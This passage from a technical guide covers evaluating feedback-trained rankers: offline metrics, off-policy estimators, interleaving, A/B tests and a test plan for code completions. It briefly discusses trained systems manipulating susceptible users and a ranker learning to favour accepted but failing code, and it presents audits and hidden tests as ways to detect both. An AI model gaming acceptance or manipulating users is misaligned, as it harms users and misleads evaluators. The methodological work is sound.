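An audit for manipulation has to include the users who are susceptible to it. Williams and colleagues advise inspecting conversations like those in training, because general tests may never trigger manipulation. Even then, if 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 100 conversations, each with a different user, has a 13% chance of including none of them. Auditors would do better to sample separately from groups that might be vulnerable and from users whose approval rose most after the ranker changed.

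## Measuring whether the trained ranker is better

At Airbnb, checking a new search ranker against old logs takes an hour or two, while an A/B test takes weeks. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* that the log check is too inaccurate to choose which rankers deserve a full test, so the company added an intermediate stage of testing. Other teams face the same trade-off, because quick tests mostly examine the scorer and only the slow ones show how users are affected.

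### Predicting held-out feedback

The easiest test is to hold out part of the log from training and check how well the scorer predicts it. AUC measures whether accepted suggestions get higher scores than rejected ones. Calibration measures whether the scores are correct as probabilities. For example, developers should accept about 30% of the suggestions scored near 0.30. A scorer can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Halving every score leaves the AUC unchanged but makes the probabilities wrong, so a threshold of 0.25 has the effect that 0.50 had before. A scorer that gives every suggestion the average acceptance rate is perfectly calibrated on average, but its AUC is 0.5.

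A scorer can even do well on both calibration and AUC without being able to rank. Suppose half of all suggestions go to developers who accept 50% of what they see, and the other half to developers who accept 10%. A scorer that simply predicts the acceptance rate of the developer's group is perfectly calibrated and has an AUC of 0.74, but it gives completions A, B and C the same score.

*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) compares accepted and rejected suggestions in 66,329 interactions at a large technology company. Accepted suggestions went to developers and projects with more past accepts, came after longer gaps, had less code before them and appeared in older versions of the editor. These features help a filter decide whether to interrupt, but they do little to help a ranker choose between candidates because they are mostly the same for every candidate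 in a request. Engineers should therefore compare the scorer with one that is not given the suggestion. The Copilot filter scored 0.780 with the suggestion and 0.631 without it.

Held-out feedback also covers only the candidates that the old ranker showed to users. It may not include the candidates that a new ranker scores highest, and those scores matter most. Meta's correlation of 0.95 between predicted and actual Love reactions has a similar limitation, because it came from chatbots that had not been trained to earn those reactions.

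### Agreement with expert labels

Experts can grade candidates that users never saw, so measuring nDCG against expert labels partly fills this gap. It tests the order directly, but by what experts consider a good result rather than what users accept. The most thorough comparison of the two standards is *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, a 2024 reproduction of earlier experiments on Baidu's search log.

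Baidu's full log has 1.2 billion sessions, plus expert grades from 0 to 4 for 397,572 query–document pairs. The original experiments found almost no benefit from correcting for position bias, but they had flaws. A random order scored higher than every model they reported, and one method used position effects copied from a software library instead of estimating them from Baidu's data. More than a fifth of the log's documents were also placeholders, such as a box listing what other people had searched for.

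The researchers removed the placeholders and trained rankers on about 1.8 million sessions. They compared three uncorrected methods with six corrections:

- **Two-tower:** the additive model with separate networks for position and relevance.
- **RegressionEM:** alternates between estimating which results users examined and which were relevant.
- **Inverse propensity scoring:** tested with two different losses, which count as two of the six.
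- **Dual learning algorithm (DLA):** trains a ranker and a position model, each of which corrects the clicks for the other.
- **Pairwise debiasing (PairD):** weights pairs of clicked and unclicked results.

The researchers repeated the comparison with three sets of input features. These results are for the strongest set, which came from a language model they had trained on Baidu's text and clicks. A lower click loss means better click predictions.

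| Training loss | Correction | DCG@10 | Click loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One document at a time | None | 7.55 | 0.221 |
| | Two-tower | 7.64 | 0.213 |
| | RegressionEM | 7.66 | 0.215 |
| | Inverse propensity | 7.44 | 0.214 |
| Whole list (softmax) | None | 7.84 | – |
| | Inverse propensity | 7.89 | – |
| | DLA | 7.89 | – |
| LambdaRank | None | 8.23 | – |
| | PairD | 8.22 | – |

All the corrections that predict clicks did so better than the uncorrected model. The corrections had a small and inconsistent effect on the expert-judged ranking, and inverse propensity scoring made it worse when the model learned from one document at a time. Changing the loss to LambdaRank improved the ranking about six times as much as the best correction. A random order scored 6.69. BM25, a standard word-matching formula that needs no training, scored 9.54 and beat every click-trained model, including those that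 had BM25's score as an input.

Corrections had larger effects when the researchers used them to train whole language models, but they did not reliably improve the results. The two-tower method raised DCG@10 from 7.25 to 7.46. Inverse propensity scoring with the softmax loss lowered it from 8.48 to 7.45.

### Did the corrections fail, or did the test?

One reading is that the corrections don't work on real searchers. They all assume that position alone determines what people examine, but real behavior is more complicated. Baidu's production ranker was also strong, which can make these methods less accurate. The researchers doubt that position and relevance were inseparable in this log, because four ways of estimating position bias gave similar answers.

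The other reading is that users and experts want different things. An annotator sees one query, while the searcher may be partway through a series of searches, with a purpose the query doesn't reveal. If so, a model can get better at serving users without scoring higher on the experts' judgments. The improved click predictions fit this reading but don't establish it, because a model can predict clicks better just by learning that people click the top result.

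A mismatch between training and testing complicates both readings. The models trained on results from the top ten, but the experts graded documents from anywhere in the top 1,000, and only 12.7% of the graded queries appeared in the training data. A ranker trained only on plausible pages learns little about recognizing bad ones, whereas BM25 can rank a page lower when it lacks the query's words. Yu and colleagues found support for this explanation in logs from another Chinese search engine, Sogou. When they added known irrelevant documents to the training data, click-trained rankers became better at separating relevant from irrelevant pages and at distinguishing degrees of relevance.

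Later work on Baidu's data has not shown that the corrections work. *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models* (De Haan and Hager, 2024) tested two fixes designed for logs from a strong ranker.

| Ranker | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.317 |
| Imitation of Baidu's own ranker | 0.353 |
| Trained on clicks, no correction | 0.366 |
| Two-tower | 0.375 |
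| Two-tower with either fix | 0.369 and 0.366 |
| Trained on expert labels | 0.539 |

The two-tower correction gave a small but significant gain, and both fixes reduced it. The gap to the label-trained ranker was far larger than that gain, even though that ranker learned from much less data. But the label-trained ranker learned from the same kind of grades, on the same kind of documents, as the test used, so its lead doesn't prove that training on labels serves users better. The lead was greatest on queries that Baidu's own ranker handled badly, which suggests that the best pages for those queries may never have reached users.

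The evidence doesn't settle which reading is right, and both probably contribute. A small rise in nDCG is a poor reason to release a ranker. A large fall is a good reason to inspect one before users see it, although AliExpress's ranker had better sales despite worse offline scores.

### Estimating a ranker's value from old logs

A different kind of offline test tries to predict how many accepts the new ranker would have earned. This is off-policy evaluation, and its basic tool is the weight from the discussion of stale feedback. If a_i is the candidate shown on request x_i, r_i is the user's reaction (1 for an accept), π₀ is the old ranker and π the new one, the inverse-propensity estimate of the new ranker's acceptance rate is

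$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i$$

The doubly robust estimate also uses a reward model's predictions, R̂:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i)\hat R(x_i,a)+\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\left(r_i-\hat R(x_i,a_i)\right)\right]$$

The doubly robust estimator gets its name because its estimate is correct on average when either the logged probabilities or the reward model is accurate. This assumes that the old ranker could have shown everything the new one shows.

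Suppose the old ranker showed A on 900 of 1,000 requests and B on 100, and developers accepted A 360 times and B 30 times. The new ranker would show each half the time, so its true acceptance rate would be 35%. Each acceptance of A gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and each acceptance of B gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The inverse-propensity estimate is (360 × 0.56 + 30 × 5)/1,000, which is also 35%.

Suppose a reward model correctly predicts a 40% acceptance rate for A but underestimates B at 20%. On its own, it would estimate 30% for the new ranker. The log contains ten more accepts of B than the model predicted, so the correction adds 10 × 5/1,000, or five percentage points. The doubly robust estimate is again 35%. Its standard error is 2.5 points, compared with 2.7 for the simpler method. The improvement is small because even a perfect model can't reliably predict a developer's individual decisions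 to accept or reject.

For a page of results, Gupta and colleagues give a version that works document by document and allows for trust bias:

$$\hat U_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_d\left[\omega(d)\hat R(d)+\frac{\omega(d)}{\rho_0(d)}\left(c_i(d)-\alpha_k\hat R(d)-\beta_k\right)\right]$$

At rank k, an irrelevant document gets a click with probability β_k and a relevant one with probability α_k + β_k, so the last bracket is the actual click minus the expected click. ω(d) is document d's weight under the new ranker's placements, and ρ₀(d) is the average of α_k over the old ranker's placements of d. The correction reduces variance as long as each predicted relevance is between zero and twice the true value. Even a mediocre model can often meet this condition.

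### When the old ranker never showed it

Both estimates are unreliable if the new ranker often shows completions that the log doesn't contain. Suppose the old ranker never showed completion D, which handles an empty list in one line and which developers would accept 60% of the time. A new ranker that shows A and D equally often would have an acceptance rate of 50%, well above the old ranker's 39%. Because the log contains no accepts for D, the inverse-propensity estimate is only 360 × 0.56/1,000 = 20%, and a team that relied on it would discard the better ranker.

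Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, prove that the estimate always falls short by the value of the choices that the old ranker never made. Here the shortfall is half of 60%, or 30 percentage points. The doubly robust estimate fills this gap with the reward model's prediction for D, which no logged reaction can correct. The test then uses the reward model to score a ranker that may have been trained to maximize that same model's scores.

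Averaging the weights over the whole log, including rejects, detects the problem. The average should be 1, but in this example it is 0.5 because half of what the new ranker would do is missing from the log.

A log of whole rankings will almost certainly have gaps. In one of Tanaka and colleagues' examples, the old ranker always puts three items in the same order, so the log covers only one of the six possible orders. Judging each position separately helps only a little, since the log still lacks six of the nine combinations of item and position. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) explains that if the old ranker does vary its order, the estimate instead has the high variance described earlier.

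Tanaka and colleagues suggest using the randomness of users instead. Even if the order never varies, people sometimes click the third item. Their method weights what follows a click, such as a purchase, by how much likelier the click would be under the new ranker:

$$\hat V_{\text{CIPS}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a\frac{p_c(x_i,a,\pi)}{p_c(x_i,a,\pi_0)}\,C_i(a)R_i(a)$$

Here p_c is the probability of a click on item a, C is 1 if the user clicked it, and R is the value of what followed the click. If the new ranker would raise an item's chance of a click from 20% to 48%, each logged purchase of that item counts 2.4 times. The method assumes that once a user has clicked an item, the rest of the list doesn't affect whether they buy it.

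This works for purchases but can't evaluate clicks themselves. If every click is worth 1, the average estimate is the total of the predicted click probabilities, so the log adds no information beyond the click model's predictions. It also can't help a code editor that shows one suggestion, because a completion that isn't shown can't be accepted. The editor has to randomize some of what it shows and log the probabilities it used. Zhang and colleagues warn that these probabilities are hard to obtain in a large system, where many components affect what users see.

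### Interleaving two rankers

Live tests avoid these problems because users react to the new ranker's actual output. The quickest is interleaving, which Joachims and colleagues used to compare rankers on a single page of results.

At Airbnb, a coin flip decides which ranker goes first. The system then takes the next unused listing from each ranker. If the two differ, they form a competing pair and appear one after the other in the order the coin decided. If they are the same, the listing appears once and neither ranker gets credit for it. Suppose the old ranker's order is a, b, c, d, e, the new ranker's is b, c, a, f, g, and the old ranker goes first:

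| Position | Listing | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | Old |
| 2 | b | New |
| 3 | c | Neither |
| 4 | d | Old |
| 5 | f | New |

A booking of f is a win for the new ranker. Airbnb counts each ranker's wins for each user, then compares how many users favored each ranker. Each ranker goes first half the time, so a user who books at random favors neither on average. This cancels out position bias, so Airbnb doesn't have to estimate it.

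Interleaving is sensitive because each person chooses between results from both rankers, so differences between people matter much less. In one check, Airbnb tested a deliberately bad ranker that moved a random listing to the top. The A/B test took weeks to detect the harm, while interleaving took one day. Overall, interleaving needed about a fiftieth of the traffic that A/B testing did.

Interleaving is faster than an A/B test but somewhat less accurate. Airbnb tested 29 rankers both ways, and the two methods agreed on the direction of the effect 82% of the time, with a correlation of 0.6 between effect sizes. That is good enough to decide what to test next, but Airbnb would have misjudged about one ranker in five if it had relied on interleaving alone. Some of the disagreement presumably comes from noise in the A/B tests.

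Zhang and colleagues traced one disagreement to a ranker that gave up some bookable listings to serve a second goal. Users who saw its full list booked as often as before. But when interleaving mixed its listings with the old ranker's, the old ranker's listings looked more attractive, and the new ranker lost badly. The same could happen to any ranker trained on whole-list rewards. In the coffee example, the expensive small jar makes the large one look cheap. Interleaving would separate the two jars and then count the small one as a failure.

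Airbnb's alternative shows each user one ranker's complete list and calculates the other's in the background. When someone books, the system compares the listing's position in the two lists. If the difference is m places, the ranker that put it higher scores 1 − γ^(m − 2), or 0 if m is 2 or less. With γ = 0.9, a listing at rank 3 in one list and rank 10 in the other scores 0.41. The main measure, which combines this score with another, correlated with A/B results at 0.65 and needed about a fifteenth of the traffic. It can mislead when one ranker makes much better use of a person's recent activity, because that ranker gets credit for interest that the other ranker's results created.

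### A/B tests and their size

An A/B test gives each user one ranker for the whole test and compares the groups. In a code editor, the test should assign a ranker to each developer rather than to each request, because developers adapt to how completion behaves. JetBrains found that developers used completion differently once a filter was blocking some requests, and a developer whose ranker changed at random between requests couldn't adapt to either one.

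Assigning developers to groups increases the number of suggestions the test needs, because one developer's reactions resemble each other. If the suggestions were independent, each group would need about 16 × 0.3 × 0.7/0.01² = 33,600 of them for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 30% to 31%. If each developer sees 100 suggestions and the correlation between reactions is 0.05, each group needs about six times as many, or 200,000 suggestions from 2,000 developers. JetBrains' test of its cloud filter was far smaller, with at most 151 developers per group.

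### Why acceptance rate is not enough

Acceptance rate is the number of accepted suggestions divided by the total number of suggestions, and a trained ranker often changes that total. These invented results are for 1,000 requests each, and a rejected suggestion wastes four seconds, as before. The last two columns show the total time saved if each accepted suggestion saves 12 seconds and if each saves 40 seconds.

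| Ranker | Shown | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Saved at 12 s | Saved at 40 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 500 | 150 | 30% | 400 s | 4,600 s |
| Stricter | 300 | 120 | 40% | 720 s | 4,080 s |
| Looser | 800 | 200 | 25% | 0 s | 5,600 s |

The stricter ranker always has the highest acceptance rate. It is the best choice if accepted suggestions save little time and the worst if they save a lot. Neither the acceptance rate nor the number of accepts is enough by itself to tell which case applies.

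A useful report gives the number of requests, suggestions shown, accepts, explicit rejects and ignored suggestions per developer per day. Counts per request would not show changes in how often developers trigger the tool. The counts matter because the acceptance rate can rise with almost no change in the number of accepts, as the figures for Cursor's Tab update imply.

Acceptance rates also depend on whether they count suggestions or lines. The review *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) cites a Copilot deployment at Zoominfo in which developers accepted 33% of suggestions but only 20% of suggested lines, so they must have accepted short suggestions more readily than long ones. A ranker that favored shorter suggestions could therefore raise the share of suggestions accepted while contributing less code.

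### A reranker tested on home visits

A test can also measure what users do after the first click. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (Ntimane, Guedes and colleagues, 2026) describes a reranker at QuintoAndar, a Latin American housing marketplace. A chat assistant finds homes that fit the user's request, a language model scores each one from 0 to 1, and the user sees the top five. The model follows written instructions and was not trained on user feedback, so this is an example of testing rather than of RLHF.

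The company ran three kinds of test:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| nDCG@5 on 960,000 labelled pairs | 0.770 to 0.865 |
| Another language model compares the two orders | Prefers the new order in 95% of 3,944 cases |
| A/B test, clicks | +5.3% |
| A/B test, scheduled visits | +4.8% |

The A/B test ran from April 7 to May 8, 2026, split users evenly and covered more than 200,000 sets of recommendations. Both increases were statistically significant and came despite an average delay of 4.2 seconds, which an offline test would not have accounted for. The system cost about 7% more to run.

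The language-model judge got the direction of the change right, but its 95% win rate did not indicate the size of the gain, which was 5%. The judge's instructions were much like the reranker's, including to respect firm requirements and look for good value, so the win rate probably partly reflects these shared criteria. A language model also produced most of the labels in the nDCG test.

Scheduled visits make the click result more convincing. A ranker could win clicks by favoring homes with flattering photographs, but people would then book fewer visits per click. If the click and visit figures have the same base, visits per click fell by only 0.5%, so the extra clicks led to visits nearly as often as the usual ones. Both groups saw five homes at a time, so the number of suggestions didn't distort the comparison. However, a scheduled visit doesn't show whether the tenant went on to rent the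 home or was happy with it.

### Time, retention and regret

After a developer accepts suggested code, the outcomes that matter are whether the code stays, whether the task takes less time, whether the developer keeps using the tool, and whether anyone regrets the code later. GitHub and Zed already measure whether the code stays. Time saved is much harder to measure, and developers' own impressions of it are an unreliable substitute.

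*AIDev* (2026), a study of coding agents on GitHub, cites evidence that acceptance rate is a better predictor of how productive developers feel than coarse measures of output are. But developers can misjudge their own speed. InfoQ's *AI Coding Tools Underperform in Field Study with Experienced Developers* (2025) describes a randomized trial that METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, ran with experienced open-source developers in early 2025. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, yet they believed they had worked faster. A ranker tuned to acceptance could plausibly widen this gap between perceived and actual speed.

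The slowdown result is out of date. METR (2026) repeated the trial from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the original study and 4% less for new recruits, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR believes the true gain is larger, because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

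A trial that compares two rankers should avoid most of this problem. Both groups keep their AI tool, and developers don't need to know which ranker they have, so they have little reason to drop out or hold back tasks.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to linking acceptance with output in a randomized setting. It combined three trials, at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer, which gave some of 4,867 developers access to Copilot earlier than others. The data included how many suggestions were shown and accepted. Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests (finished pieces of work submitted for review), with a standard error of 10 percentage points, giving a plausible range of about 6% to 46%.

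Newer employees gained more from Copilot, and DX's *Copilot's impact on productivity*, a summary of the trials, reports that longer-serving developers were 4.3% less likely to accept suggestions. These findings are consistent with each other, but they compare groups of developers rather than rankers. The trials randomized access to Copilot and used the same ranking for everyone, so they can't show whether a ranker that raises acceptance would also raise output.

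Much of a gain in accepted code may well disappear before release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers to compare activity after they adopted AI tools with that of similar developers a year earlier. Adopting autocomplete was associated with 228% more lines of code, 36% more commits (saved sets of changes) and 10% more releases. The study isn't randomized, though its result for autocomplete is broadly in line with the earlier trials. Counting accepted lines would overstate the gain in releases. Releases are closer to what a company wants, but a change of ranker would probably affect them too little to detect.

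Retention and regret take longer to observe. Of the three labels in Chai's 30-day test, the one that lengthened conversations most retained the fewest users, and a shorter test would have favored it. Measuring regret requires asking users directly or waiting for a later event, as when the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study learned what they had bought. For code, evaluators can track reverted changes and bugs traced to accepted lines, or ask developers a week later whether they would accept the suggestion again.

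### A test plan for the running example

Suppose the team has trained a new ranker for the completions A, B and C, with a threshold of 0.25. Before training, it reserved a hidden set of programming tasks with automatic tests, including one for an empty list. The team uses these tests to measure quality and never includes their results in the reward.

1. **Check the scores.** Test on a later week and on developers absent from training. Compare the AUC with that of a scorer that can't see the suggestion, and check calibration near 0.25.
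2. **Run the hidden tests.** Let both rankers choose a completion for each task, and compare how many of the chosen programs pass.
3. **Estimate from the log.** Use the doubly robust method on data from the small share of requests where the old ranker chose at random. Check that the weights average about 1, and drop only rankers that are clearly worse.
4. **Run an A/B test.** Assign about 2,000 developers to each ranker for four weeks. Record the daily counts, the characters that survive after ten minutes and after a day, and the time from opening a task to finishing it.
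5. **Decide by a rule written in advance.** For example, release the new ranker if surviving characters rise, task time doesn't, and the hidden pass rate falls by no more than one point.
6. **Keep a comparison group.** Leave 5% of developers on the old ranker for three months, and compare retention, reverted code and answers to the one-week question.

The hidden tests are the most useful measure here because A fails them and B passes. Developers accept A 40% of the time and B 30%, so a ranker trained on acceptance learns to show A and would win an A/B test that counts accepts. A would also score well on surviving characters, because a developer who never tries an empty list will keep the code.

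The tests stay useful only while they are kept out of training. If the team tries fifty rankers and keeps the one that passes most often, it is optimizing against the tests by hand, and the selection error described earlier also applies to them. New tasks for each release, written by people who haven't seen the ranker's output, reduce this error.
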